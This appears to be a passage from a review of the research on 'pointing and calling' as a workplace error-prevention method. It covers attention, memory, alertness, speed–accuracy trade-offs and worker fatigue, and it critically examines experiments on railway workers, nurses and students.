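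The last difference could matter. When Varao Sousa and colleagues looked only at the first passage each student read, they found no reliable difference between reading aloud and reading silently. That left about 70 students in each of their two samples, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the evidence for better concentration comes mainly from people who had switched between the two, and a worker who always makes the call doesn't experience that contrast.

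In both experiments, people's minds were wandering at roughly a quarter to a third of the interruptions while they read aloud. Franklin and colleagues had 26 people listen to recordings of two readers and judge when the readers' minds were wandering. The listeners were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. So a supervisor who hears a clear "signal red" knows that the driver made the call, but not whether she was thinking about the signal.

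A call lasts a second or two, which leaves less time for attention to drift than a story does. It is also far more familiar than a story read for the first time, so it may need less thought. Neither experiment shows which difference matters more.

### Remembering the setting but not the machine

In 2003 Takahashi and Haga tested whether pointing and calling helps people remember an instruction, as a plant worker must do until she reaches the machine. Sixteen students saw an instruction on a screen for four seconds. It gave the name of a device, its model number and a four-digit setting, such as "1A motor 1954". In some blocks of trials they pointed at the instruction and read it aloud, and in others they read it silently with their hands on their thighs. After doing another task for one or 30 seconds, they saw 16 devices that differed only in model number, and had to find the right one and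 type in the setting. Each student did 32 trials in each of the four conditions.

The students made fewer errors when they had pointed and called, but they improved only at entering the right setting, which they had to recall. They did not get significantly better at picking out the right device, which they only had to recognise. At a real plant, choosing the wrong device could be as dangerous as entering the wrong setting.

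This is nearly the reverse of what happens with word lists. *The Production Effect Interacts With Serial Positions* summarises evidence that people who say a whole list aloud recognise its words better but do not recall them better. Takahashi and Haga's students said every instruction in a block aloud, so one might have expected the same pattern.

The results may differ partly because the students had to remember just one instruction for a short time, rather than learn dozens of words. The order of the words in the instruction may also have helped. The 2023 meta-analysis found that speaking improves recall of words from late in a list but not from early in it, perhaps because people cannot silently rehearse the earlier words while saying new ones. In Takahashi and Haga's example, the setting came last. A study could easily test this explanation by putting the setting first.

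Students in the study always pointed and spoke together, so either could have produced the benefit. Takahashi and Haga did not report whether the benefit was greater after 30 seconds than after one, as it should be if the method works by improving memory. Some students' accounts suggested that pointing and calling interfered with memorising. A plant might therefore do better to let workers choose how to memorise an instruction and then make them check the model number again at the machine.

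### Catching an error at once

Takahashi and Haga's students had to rely on memory because the instruction had disappeared, but in most railway checks the driver acts at once on something she can still see. Participants in the railway institute's 1994 test also responded straight away, and calling alone more than halved their wrong button presses. Better memory for the signal later is unlikely to explain that drop. Kajita's participants also made fewer errors without remembering more.

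The best evidence that speaking itself can help people catch errors comes from proofreading. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner (2022) asked people to look for mistakes in short texts. *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (Nebel, 2022) describes their second experiment, in which each text contained one to five errors of grammar or word choice that an ordinary spelling and grammar check might miss. People read some texts aloud, some silently, and some silently in Sans Forgetica, a font that is deliberately hard to read. They found far more errors when they read aloud than in either silent condition.

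Reading aloud helped people find errors in text they could still see, so the benefit was not to later memory. Slower reading does not seem to explain it, because a difficult font, which should also slow people down and stop them from skipping over mistakes, did not help. Most likely, people reading silently often see the word they expect, whereas reading aloud makes them deal with each word actually on the page. They may also hear that a sentence sounds wrong.

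The participants did not notice the benefit. Nebel reports that they rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally good for proofreading, both before and after the task. In their second experiment, Roberts and colleagues likewise found that people did not expect to score better on passages they had read aloud. If workers are no better at judging this, their opinions of calling, dismissive or enthusiastic, are weak evidence of whether it works.

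Reading aloud gives a proofreader a good chance of hearing errors because they are in the words she reads, but it may not help a driver who has forgotten the speed limit, because she can read her speedometer aloud correctly and hear nothing wrong.

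## What does pointing add to looking?

Pointing makes people more likely to look at the right thing, and just before the hand moves, they see more clearly at the place they are about to point to. It may add little if they are already looking there. People who point can still miss a detail in plain view, and in one set of experiments pointing did not help nurses tell similar drug names apart.

### Attention arrives before the hand

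People can attend to something without looking straight at it. For example, a train driver can keep her eyes on the track while paying attention to a passenger at the edge of the platform. In *Reorienting attention across the horizontal and vertical meridians*, Rizzolatti, Riggio and colleagues (1987) argued that people shift this kind of attention by preparing to move. According to their premotor theory, someone who plans to look at a place or reach for it is already attending to it, even if she never makes the movement.

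The psychologists Schneider and Deubel describe their main test of this link in a 2002 review. Participants looked at the centre of a screen with a row of characters on either side, and a cue told them which character to look at next. Before their eyes had time to move, one of the characters briefly turned into either an E or a mirror-image E, and participants had to report which. They did well if the letter appeared exactly where they were about to look, but little better than guessing if it appeared one degree to the side, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Even when they knew in advance where the letter would be, they recognised it best when their eyes were about to move there.

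In 1998 the two psychologists and a colleague, Paprotta, repeated the experiment with pointing instead of eye movements. Participants again recognised the letter best when it appeared where they were about to point. So preparing to point at something can help a person see it better before her arm has moved.

The improvement covers only a small area. Smith and Schenk, in *The Premotor Theory of Attention*, describe an experiment by Fischer in which people saw no better when the test item was merely on the same side of the screen as the place they were going to point at. Waving a hand towards a control panel is therefore unlikely to help a worker see any particular lamp more clearly.

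Smith and Schenk reject the strongest version of the premotor theory, in which attending to a place is the same as planning a movement to it. Part of their evidence is a patient who had been unable to move her eyes since birth but could still direct her attention voluntarily. Supporters of the theory can reply that she may have been able to plan eye movements she could not carry out. Under a rival account, people must attend to a place before they can plan a movement there. The dispute hardly matters for pointing and calling, because on either account a worker who is about to point at a signal will attend to it.

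### How quickly attention can leave

In *Delayed Saccades, but Not Delayed Manual Aiming Movements, Require Visual Attention Shifts*, Deubel and Schneider (2003) tested whether attention stays at the hand's target until the hand moves. Six people kept their eyes on the centre of a circle of 12 characters. A ring first marked where the E or mirror-image E would appear, then an arrow showed them where to point. They waited for a tone before pointing, and the letter flashed just after it.

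If the tone came with the arrow or a tenth of a second later, participants were much worse at recognising a letter away from where they were about to point, even though they knew where it would be. If the tone came at least 0.3 seconds after the arrow, they recognised the letter equally well in either place. By then they had apparently planned the movement and could attend to something else while they waited to make it. In a similar task with eye movements, six other people kept their attention where they were about to look, even when they had to wait 1.2 seconds.

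This suggests that pointing alone holds attention only briefly. A conductor knows long before her train stops that she will point at the board, so she may have planned the gesture and turned her attention elsewhere by the time she makes it. Schneider and Deubel also report that when people pointed at the same place throughout a block of trials, they no longer saw better there, whereas repeated eye movements to one place continued to help. That experiment had not yet been published, so it deserves some caution. But both results suggest that the benefit of pointing depends heavily on the eyes following the finger, and would shrink if workers kept pointing but stopped looking.

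### What the pointer stops watching

When attention moves to the hand's target, it also leaves other places. Hanning, Wollenberg and colleagues (2022) measured this loss in *Eye and hand movements disrupt attentional control*. Ten people, including one of the researchers, watched four patches of flickering visual noise. One patch showed a pattern tilted left or right for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to report the direction. The researchers told them which patch to attend to, and the tilt appeared there in 75% of trials. Meanwhile, arrows signaled them to look at one of the patches, reach for one, or do both.

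Participants judged the tilt of the patch they were trying to attend to less accurately whenever they prepared to look or reach elsewhere. When they prepared to look at one patch and reach for another, they did no better at the attended patch than at irrelevant ones. In a second experiment with six people, the researchers made attending easier by showing only one patch, always in a known place, but preparing a movement still made people worse at seeing the tilt. Hanning and colleagues acknowledge that reading the arrows may have caused some of the difficulty.

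A person can keep some attention on one thing while moving a hand towards another. Tohoku University's *Visual Processing Before Moving Hands* gives the example of someone who reaches for a coffee mug while working at a computer. In experiments that Wu and others published in 2023, the university's researchers recorded the brain's electrical response to visual stimuli, which grows when a person attends to them. People processed what was at the hand's destination even when they were deliberately attending to something far from it. The attention around the hand's destination also covered a much narrower area than deliberate attention did. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of attention are separate.

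For a train driver checking one signal, losing sight of the surroundings for a moment may be acceptable. It could be more dangerous for a car driver, who has to watch for pedestrians and other cars at the same time. *Measurement of eye-moving and error-preventing effect in case of finger-pointing and call* (Miyazawa, Nakahira and Okamoto, 2016) describes a planned experiment on this but reports no results. Participants would point in turn at the mirrors of a stationary car on a screen, and press a key whenever a letter appeared in a mirror or on the road ahead. The researchers predicted that people who pointed would miss fewer letters where they were pointing and more letters elsewhere.

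Kishi, Nakano and colleagues (2015), in *Effect on Visual Movement when Conducting "Finger Pointing and Calling"*, tested drivers in a simulator. The drivers moved their eyes more at junctions when they pointed and called, which the researchers thought would probably reduce misjudgements. If the drivers had several places to point at, the method may have made them look around more. But we can't tell from eye movements alone whether they noticed more hazards. A useful follow-up would have a child step out from a place the drivers had not been told to point at.

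### Pointing at something already in view

When a worker would have looked at the object anyway, pointing at it can help only if the hand movement adds something to the eye movement.

Researchers disagree about whether pointing adds anything to looking. Smith and Schenk describe an experiment by Jonikaitis and Deubel in which people saw a target better when they were about to look at it and reach for it than when they were about to do only one. Khan, Song and McPeek found no such gain. Hanning and colleagues also found that people did about equally well whether the eye and hand were aimed at the same target or at separate ones. All these experiments tested vision in the instant before a movement, so a worker who holds her finger on a dial for a second or two might benefit in some other way. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect a large gain for somebody who is already looking.

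The better-supported benefit is that pointing makes people look in the first place. In Haga's eye-movement study, pointing reduced the average number of failures to look at the side frame from 14.9 to 2.6 in 60 trials, a drop of about 83%. If all the errors in a job came from failing to look, pointing might prevent a similar share of them, but Haga's task was too easy to test this.

Haga also concluded that when the pointers' eyes did not reach the frame, they stopped closer to it, falling short by an average of 0.72 frames, compared with 1.25 for the others. But stopping at the next frame counted as a distance of one, so the average could be below one only if Haga counted some students who never missed as zero. The difference may just be another sign that the pointers missed less often.

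The instructions may have exaggerated the effect of pointing. Haga told the students in the group that didn't point to avoid unnecessary movements, and some may have kept their eyes still as well as their hands. Students who had to point at every shape could also have inferred that every shape was important. Had Haga told a third group only to look at every shape, the comparison would have shown how much of the benefit came from pointing.

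Once their eyes reached the shape, the pointers looked at it for 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the others. Kelly and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Park and others, where people who pointed while studying an illustrated text looked at the illustration sooner and for longer. They also made more connections between the picture and the text. In Haga's study, the extra time did little to help people notice the gap in the last triangle, perhaps because they were only trying to tell triangles from squares. A driver checking whether a lamp is lit may likewise look straight at it without noticing that its glass is cracked.

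### Similar drug names

Japanese health workers commonly point at drugs and prescriptions to avoid mix-ups. *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016) tested whether this works. Sixteen people saw four drug names at a time and decided as quickly and accurately as they could whether a target name was among them. The number of names resembling the target varied. People who pointed looked at each name more often and for longer, but they made fewer errors only when exactly one similar name was present.

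Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that pointing prevents errors mainly in tasks where people make many of them. This is plausible, since pointing can't prevent errors that people weren't going to make. But a benefit in only one condition of a small study could also be due to chance, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on the result.

Another problem is that nurses may read drug names differently from other people. The examiners' summary of a doctoral thesis describes three experiments in which nurses, and students with no special knowledge of drugs, looked for a target among six names. The nurses had more trouble than the students telling the real name from similar made-up ones. Pointing, with or without calling, reduced errors only among the students. The examiners concluded that the method suits simple objects that need little interpretation and is not a cure-all.

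The thesis suggests that nurses rely more on what they know and less on individual letters. A nurse who expects a box of hydralazine may read "hydralazine" on a box of hydroxyzine. Pointing keeps her eyes on the label, but she can still see the word she expects. Calling out the name did not solve the problem either, although reading aloud helps proofreaders. Perhaps a nurse who has misread a short, familiar name says the wrong one without noticing, whereas a proofreader hears a whole sentence, in which a mistake can sound odd.

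These results are a reason not to rely on experiments with students to predict how well a check will work for professionals. A hospital could also make similar drug names easier to tell apart, for example by capitalizing the letters that differ, as in hydrALAzine and hydrOXYzine. A nurse who pointed at such a label would have those letters right above her finger.

### Brain responses after pointing and naming

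Kelly and colleagues investigated whether pointing at something and naming it change how people see the next thing. They analysed results from 24 students, after excluding eight others for noisy recordings or not following instructions. A blue square and a green square appeared side by side for one second, with a small white circle under one of them. Depending on the condition, students pointed at the marked square, said its colour, or did both. Two seconds after the squares disappeared, a single square in a different shade of blue or green appeared in the centre of the screen. Students pressed a button to show whether it was in the same colour category as the marked square, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response.

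The researchers analysed three parts of this response. They link the first, about a tenth of a second after the square appeared, to early visual attention. They link the second, a tenth of a second later, to matching what a person sees with what she has just seen, and the third to the meaning of what she sees. The table shows the average response in microvolts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

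| Time after the second square appeared | Pointed | Named | Did both | Response to simply looking, if the effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–125 ms | 1.88 | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| 190–230 ms | 2.06 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 2.01 |
| 300–500 ms | 1.99 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.90 |

In all three periods, the response was more positive after pointing than after naming. When students did both, the earliest response fell between those after pointing alone and naming alone, and did not differ reliably from either. The two later responses closely resembled those after naming alone. Kelly and colleagues had expected the first two responses after doing both to resemble those after pointing. They suggest that pointing mainly affects early attention, while naming brings in meaning, which soon dominates.

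They also conclude that the effects of pointing and naming do not add together, because if they did, doing both would have had a larger effect than doing either alone. However, this assumes that both actions push the response in the same direction. If just looking would have produced an early response of 1.74 microvolts, then pointing raised it by 0.14 and naming lowered it by 0.17. Adding both changes to 1.74 gives 1.71, which is the response when students did both. The other two rows work the same way. The researchers would have needed a condition in which students just looked to find out whether the effects add, and they acknowledge that the lack of one is their study's largest limitation.

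The students performed about equally well after each action, making errors on 2% or 3% of trials in every condition, with average response times that differed by only 10 milliseconds. The experiment was not designed to test whether pointing or naming prevents mistakes, so the brain responses cannot explain why people in other experiments made fewer mistakes. Pointing may also have added little because the white circle already showed students which square mattered.

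Afterwards, almost all the students said they had silently named the colour while pointing. If people do this in other experiments too, some of the benefit of pointing alone may come from this silent naming. A worker who has to check things quietly might then get that benefit too, since she may name the object in her head without being told to.

### Naming what one is looking for

Before a worker can point at something, she has to find it. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments by Lupyan and Swingley (2012) in which people searching for pictures of objects found them faster when they said the objects' names. The benefit was greater for things whose name suggests a typical appearance. Saying "banana" helped more than saying "Pop-Tart", perhaps because bananas are nearly always yellow, while Pop-Tarts come in many colours.

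In most versions of pointing and calling, the worker speaks only after she has found the object, which would be too late for this benefit. A conductor might do better to say "striped board" as the train enters the station, then point when she sees the board. The name of a drug should help less, because it has little to do with what the box looks like. Saying "small blue box" might work better, as long as the packaging stays the same.

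Naming an object can also make people lose some detail. Kelly and colleagues discuss an experiment by Bae and others in which people tried to reproduce a colour on a colour wheel. Their choices shifted away from the boundaries between colours and towards more typical ones, especially when they had to remember the colour for almost a second. The researchers thought that people had silently named the colour and that the name had biased their judgement towards a standard example. Someone who calls "normal" when a gauge is near its limit might similarly judge it safer than it is, which calling the number would avoid.

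### Does moving the body deepen processing?

Supporters of pointing and calling sometimes argue that people take things in more deeply when they use their bodies. The enactment effect appears to support this, since people remember an instruction such as "clap your hands" better if they carry it out.

But clapping is a different movement from knocking or waving, so it can help her remember which instruction she received. Pointing is nearly the same movement whatever the object is. In this way it is like saying "yes" to every word on a list, which did not help the students in MacLeod and colleagues' study remember the words. Watanabe's experiment on remembering instructions does not show whether pointing alone helps, because participants called as well as pointed.

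The direction of the finger does change from one object to the next. If movement helps memory by making each item distinctive, pointing should help people remember where things were more than what they were. The evidence roughly fits this. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ouwehand and others in which young and older adults remembered the locations of pictures better after pointing at them than after naming them or just looking. In a study by Chum and others, people remembered the locations of shapes better if they had touched them on a screen. But in 2019 Ouwehand and others found that pointing at objects made people worse at remembering the objects themselves.

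One possible reason is that people who point attend more to an object's position and so less to what it is. Whatever the reason, the 2019 result makes it hard to believe that moving the body always deepens processing. A technician who has to return to a faulty switch in a row of forty might benefit from pointing at it. If she has to report what was wrong with the switch, saying it aloud or writing it down would help her more.

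### When the risk is looking at the wrong thing

Pointing selects a place, so it should help most where people are likely to act on the wrong one. For example, a driver with several signals in front of her has to decide which one is for her own track before she can point at it. In the 1996 experiment on wrong signals, participants called out as well as pointed, so the result does not show how much pointing contributed.

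The striped board in New York suits the method even better. If the conductor has to raise her arm at an awkward angle to point at it, the train is in the wrong place, so she can tell without reading anything or judging whether the board looks normal.

Pointing helps much less when the worker has already chosen the wrong object. If she is supposed to close valve 12B but remembers the instruction as 12A, she will look for 12A, point at it and call out its number, with no mismatch to alert her. To catch the mistake, she would have to point at the written instruction as well, then compare its number with the one on the valve.

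## Could the benefit come only from being more alert or slower to act?

A short wait can prevent some of the errors that pointing prevents, especially if people use the time to keep looking. There is less evidence that pointing and calling works by making people more alert, although Japanese safety training relies heavily on that idea. If either explanation is right, it hardly matters what the worker points at or says.

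### Five phases of consciousness

Safety trainers in Japan often explain alertness with a scale by Kunie Hashimoto, a professor at Nihon University, that divides consciousness into five phases and rates the reliability of each. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare includes the scale in its training for care facilities. *부주의의 심리학(2)* (정, 2020), a Korean article on the psychology of inattention, adds the brain waves that Hashimoto associated with each phase.

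| Phase | State of mind | When it occurs | Brain waves | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unconscious | Sleep, seizures | Delta | 0 |
| I | Dull | Tiredness, drowsiness | Theta | 0.9 or less |
| II | Normal, relaxed | Rest, routine work | Alpha | 0.99 to 0.99999 |
| III | Normal, clear | Active work | Beta | 0.999999 or more |
| IV | Overexcited | Panic | Beta, or waves typical of epilepsy | 0.9 or less |

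If reliability means the proportion of actions a person gets right, someone in phase III makes at most one error in a million actions, while someone in phase II makes between one in 100,000 and one in 100. According to 정, Hashimoto found that two-thirds to three-quarters of workers were in phase II, and that they did most familiar work in that state. They could not just decide to stay in phase III, because the frontal lobes tire quickly. Hashimoto therefore wanted employers to make routine work safe for relaxed people. He recommended pointing and calling as a way to switch to phase III when something unusual came up.

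Railways use the method quite differently, as part of routine work. For example, a conductor calls the departure time at every station. 정 warns that the method stops working if people use it all the time.

The ministry also claims that pointing and calling can bring people down from phase IV to phase III, and a familiar routine may steady someone who is panicking. But if the same gesture can both rouse a sleepy worker and calm a frantic one, almost any improvement will seem to confirm the theory unless researchers measure the worker's state before and after the gesture.

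The reliability figures for the phases fit poorly with the railway institute's test. Participants who neither pointed nor called pressed the right button 97.62% of the time, which is below the range for phase II. Those who did both were right 99.62% of the time, far from the 99.9999% of phase III. Some tasks produce more errors than others, so no state of mind can have a single reliability for all tasks, and the lower score doesn't mean that the participants who did neither were half asleep.

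### Alert to the wrong thing

The ministry's physiological argument is that moving the jaw and arm muscles sends signals that stimulate the brain. This might make a worker more alert in general, but it would not make her attend to the right thing. 정 describes a man who was concentrating on adjusting an automatic machine. Just as he solved the problem, the arm of an industrial robot behind him extended and seriously injured him. 정 assumes he was in phase III at the time.

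Writers on pointing and calling do not always separate alertness from attention. In his 2007 list of explanations, Haga put the rise from phase II to phase III under directing attention, not arousal. The distinction matters because a method that only raises alertness should help a driver notice both the signal she points at and an unexpected person on the track. Directing her attention to the signal may make her slightly worse at noticing the person.

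### Why people miss things during long watches

Alertness seems most likely to matter when people spend a long time waiting for something rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. After about half an hour they missed more of them. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other monitoring tasks.

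Monotony may lower arousal, in which case an occasional gesture and call might restore it. Alternatively, the effort of monitoring may gradually wear people out, so frequent gestures could make things worse by giving a tired person more to do. Both explanations fit the hour-long experiment by Shigemori and colleagues, in which moderate gestures reduced errors and vigorous ones increased them.

정 describes an experiment in which researchers offered students money for a high score in a popular computer game and recorded their brain waves. The students first produced the beta waves that Hashimoto associated with phase III, but after 20 to 30 minutes, every student showed brief periods of alpha waves. 정 takes this to mean that their attention had lapsed even though the task was enjoyable, but alpha waves alone do not show that they were playing any worse.

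Makeig compared brain waves with mistakes. Thirteen people listened for bursts of sound, about ten a minute, against a noisy background. The proportion they missed, measured over 33-second periods, rose and fell widely within each session, and the strength of several kinds of brain wave changed with it. Some of these cycles lasted more than four minutes and others about 90 seconds. In similar recordings, theta waves, which Hashimoto linked to drowsiness, began to increase about ten seconds before people missed a sound.

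If a lapse can develop in ten seconds, a conductor who made a call at the last station may no longer be alert when she reaches the next one. She would need to make the call just before each action, as railways generally require. An occasional gesture, such as one every half-hour to wake people up, would come too late for most lapses.

### The Yerkes–Dodson law

Hashimoto's scale resembles the better-known Yerkes–Dodson law. According to the popular form of that law, people perform best at a medium level of arousal, and the best level is lower for difficult tasks. A graph of performance against arousal is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

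The original experiment tested how punishment affects learning in mice, and had little to do with human alertness. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the lighter of two boxes by giving them electric shocks when they entered the darker one. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks made them learn faster when the difference was obvious. In *Yerkes-Dodson* (1994), the psychologist Karl Teigen traced how later writers turned this result into a law about motivation, anxiety or arousal.

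People probably do make more mistakes when they are very sleepy or terrified. The law is a broader claim, that performance follows the same curve across many tasks and kinds of arousal, and the evidence for that is weak. Researchers can also use it too easily to explain results after the fact, by saying that a worker was too relaxed if pointing reduced her errors and already alert enough if it increased them. To predict the result, they would need to know beforehand where she was on the curve and where its peak was for that task.

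### Blood flow in the brain

Two small experiments described by IEEE EMBS tested whether pointing and calling activates the brain. The researchers used near-infrared light to measure changes in oxygen-rich blood, which tends to increase where brain cells are more active. In the first experiment, four men and a woman drove in a simulator. When a traffic signal came into view, they read it silently, called it out, pointed at it, or pointed and called. Blood flow at the front of the brain increased most when they pointed and called.

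In the second experiment, five people looked at traffic signs on a computer screen for ten seconds at a time. Between signs they rested for 30 seconds and tried to think of nothing. When a sign appeared, they either pointed and called or only imagined doing so. Activity at the front of the brain increased by about the same amount in both cases, but activity in the visual area increased much more when they actually pointed and called.

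If the frontal activity reflects alertness, this result counts against the ministry's argument, because people became just as alert without moving their jaws or arms. But the frontal activity may not reflect alertness, because the frontal lobes also help people plan movements and speech, and people may do this planning even when they only imagine moving or speaking. The difference in the visual area might mean that real pointing does more to direct the eyes.

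The researchers suggested that drivers could imagine pointing and calling, so they could keep both hands on the wheel. Neither experiment measured errors, and five people are too few to support this advice. But imagined pointing would be a useful condition in a study of errors, because it removes the movement while keeping the thought of the signal.

### Separating alertness from directed attention

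Researchers could use other measures of alertness, such as pupil size or heart rate, but other things affect these too. Pupils widen when people become more aroused, but also when they think harder or look at something darker, so researchers would have to keep the screen's brightness constant. Heart rate tends to increase with arousal, but raising an arm and speaking can also increase it.

A control group that moved and spoke just as much, but in ways irrelevant to the task, would help solve this problem. Suppose a signal appears on a screen and participants have to press the matching button. The table shows which explanations predict fewer errors than when participants only look and press.

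| What participants do | Alertness | Pause | Directed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point at the signal and call it before pressing | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Point at a blank patch and say "apple" after the signal appears | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| Point at a blank patch and say "apple" before the signal appears | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Keep still and wait before pressing | No change | Fewer | No change |

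The third group is the most useful for testing alertness, because they finish gesturing before there is any signal to attend to. If this group made far fewer errors and had wider pupils when the signal appeared, that would be good evidence for the arousal explanation. If they made just as many errors, alertness would look less important, although saying "apple" might also have distracted them. The blank patch should be close to where the signal will appear, so participants don't have to move their eyes far.

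Adding a second signal a few seconds after the first, somewhere participants had not pointed, would also help distinguish alertness from directed attention. Alertness should reduce errors on both signals, since it should not disappear as soon as participants press the button, while directed attention should reduce errors only on the first.

### How waiting for more evidence reduces errors

Decisions are subject to a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose a driver has to decide whether a distant signal is red or green, and each glimpse favours the right answer 60% of the time. If she decides once one answer has three more glimpses in its favour than the other, she is wrong about 23% of the time and takes an average of eight glimpses. If she waits for a lead of five, she is wrong 12% of the time but needs 19 glimpses on average.

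The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two answers, replaces separate glimpses with a continuous flow of evidence. A running total starts at zero and drifts towards the right answer at an average rate *v*. Random noise of size *s* also pushes it up and down. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches an upper bound at +*a* before a lower bound at −*a*, and the wrong answer if it reaches the lower bound first. The error rate and the average time to decide are:

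error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

The tanh term equals one minus twice the error rate. When errors are rare, it is close to one, so the decision takes about as long as it would without noise.

The table shows how much caution would be needed to match the railway institute's results. With both *v* and *s* set to 1, it lists the bound that produces each error rate and the average decision time at that bound, in arbitrary units.

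| What participants did | Error rate | Bound (*a*) | Mean decision time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.38% | 1.86 | 1.77 | |
| Called only | 1.00% | 2.30 | 2.25 | 27% |
| Pointed only | 0.75% | 2.44 | 2.41 | 36% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% | 2.78 | 2.76 | 56% |

Greater caution could therefore produce the whole reduction in errors if decisions took about 56% longer. This is only an illustration, because the values of *v* and *s* are arbitrary and not fitted to the data, and Kiyomiya's version of the task had five signals rather than two.

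In the model, better attention would affect decision time differently from greater caution. If pointing helped participants see the signal more clearly, evidence might build up faster. Keeping the bound at 1.86 and raising *v* from 1 to 1.5 also reduces errors from 2.38% to 0.38%, but decisions take about 31% less time. With both faster evidence and a higher bound, such as *v* = 1.25 and *a* = 2.23, errors fall by the same amount and the decision time stays at 1.77.

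Such a mixture could explain why Haga found no significant difference in reaction times in the 1996 experiment. But that result is weaker evidence against caution alone than it looks, because reaction time includes seeing the signal and moving the finger as well as deciding. Suppose participants took half a second to respond and spent 0.2 seconds of that deciding. Taking 56% longer to decide would add only 0.11 seconds, or 22% of the whole reaction time, which a small experiment could fail to detect.

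### Waiting without looking

In the model, the driver becomes more accurate because she keeps collecting evidence until she reaches the higher bound. If she has already decided, making her wait to press the button only delays the same answer. A delay can help only if she treats her first impression as provisional and keeps looking at the signal. Pointing may encourage this by keeping her eyes on it.

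Gathering more evidence can also make errors more likely if the evidence is misleading. For the conductor who has learned last month's timetable, everything she sees on the clock supports the wrong departure time, so *v* in the model is −1 instead of 1. Raising the bound from 1.86 to 2.78 makes her slower and increases her error rate, the chance that she sends the train off early, from 97.6% to 99.6%.

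A fixed delay is also an inefficient way to gather evidence. If the driver must watch for a set time and then choose the answer the evidence favors, she needs about 7.1 units of time to reduce her error rate to 0.38%. If she can stop as soon as she is sure enough, she reaches the same error rate in 2.76 units on average. The fixed delay wastes time on obvious signals and may still be too short for unclear ones.

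Some experiments suggest that people benefit from a delay even in simple tasks. Shigemori and colleagues found that when people had to choose the larger of two numbers, giving them one second to attend to the task helped about as much as pointing. In *A methodological note on evaluating performance in a sustained-attention-to-response task*, Seli and others (2013) delayed people's responses in a task where they had to press for most items but hold back for a rare one. People made fewer errors as the delay got longer. Calling out black and white circles may also have helped Shigemori's participants by delaying their responses.

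Experiments with the day–night task tested more directly whether young children need to think about the task during the delay. In this task, a child has to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Diamond, Kirkham and Amso (2002), in *Conditions under which young children can hold two rules in mind and inhibit a prepotent response*, found that four-year-olds gave many more correct answers when they had to wait while the experimenter chanted a line telling them to think about the answer. Ling, Wong and Diamond (2016), in *Do children need reminders on the day-night task, or simply some way to prevent them from responding too quickly?*, found that a chant unrelated to the task also helped. The children seemed to need time for the obvious wrong answer to fade, rather than a reminder of the rule.

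Barker and Munakata (2015) came to the opposite conclusion in *Time Isn't of the Essence*. In their task, three-year-olds had to open some boxes and leave others closed. Reminding the children of the rule improved their performance, but making them wait without a reminder did not. Perhaps extra time is enough for a child who remembers the rule but thinks of the wrong answer first, while a child who has lost track of the rule needs a reminder.

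Adult workers sometimes act too quickly and sometimes forget what they need to know. A train driver who sees a green light and starts to release the brake may stop herself if something delays her for a second. But if she has forgotten that the light is for the neighbouring track, the extra second is unlikely to remind her.

Software can delay people while giving them something useful to examine. Volkamer and others, in *User experiences of TORPEDO* (2017), tested an add-on that helps people recognise fraudulent e-mails. When someone moves the cursor over a link, the add-on shows where the link really leads and briefly prevents them from opening it. People identified many more fraudulent e-mails with the add-on than without it, but the comparison doesn't show how much the delay contributed, because the add-on also made the address easier to see. Testing the delay and the display separately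 would help distinguish their effects.

### More checks, more fatigue

If movement keeps people alert, more pointing and calling might prevent more errors. Sudo and Kiyohara (2020), in *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, tested this at a pharmaceutical factory in Fukushima. Workers there already pointed and called when measuring ingredients into a tank, reading its temperature, and checking that its hydraulic lid would not catch anyone.

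Thirty workers did their usual amount of pointing and calling for ten working days. After a five-day break in the study, they did three times as much for another ten days. Tripling the amount was the most the researchers thought the production line could accommodate. At the end of each day, workers marked their tiredness on a line from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst they could imagine).

| Where workers felt tired | Usual number of checks | Three times as many | Increase |
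|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 36.9 | 39.3 | 2.4 |
| Mouth | 38.4 | 39.8 | 1.4 |
| Legs | 41.4 | 42.1 | 0.7 |
| Eyes | 43.0 | 45.9 | 2.9 |
| Mind | 45.3 | 49.2 | 3.9 |

The increases in tiredness of the arms, eyes and mind were small but statistically reliable. Sudo and Kiyohara thought the workers' mouths were not much more tired because the workers only had to speak loudly enough to hear themselves, and the extra calls added little to their usual talking.

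Every worker did the extra checks in the second period, so something else could have made them more tired then. They also reported more fatigue in their arms, mouths, eyes and minds over the days of each period, and some of this may have carried over despite the break. But if workers had just been annoyed by the study and given higher ratings for everything, they should have rated their legs as more tired too. Having half the workers start with the extra checks would have made the result more convincing.

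There were no errors (accidents, incidents or near misses) in either period, so the study does not show whether the extra checks made work safer. The factory usually reports about 17 such events a year, which is about 1.4 per 20 days if people work 240 days a year. At that rate, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 20 days. The extra checks could have halved or doubled the error rate without anyone noticing.

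The study also doesn't show that pointing and calling is more tiring than doing no checks, because workers pointed and called in both periods. Sudo and Kiyohara mention an earlier report that people felt less tired when they used the method. Checks may make dull work less monotonous until there are so many that they become a chore.

### Hurrying to make up the time

Even a check that isn't tiring takes time. If a worker makes 300 checks in a shift and each takes two seconds, she spends ten minutes on them. Tripling the checks would add another twenty. Unless her employer allows for the extra time, she may hurry the rest of her work, or the checks themselves, as Kajita suspected participants did under time pressure.

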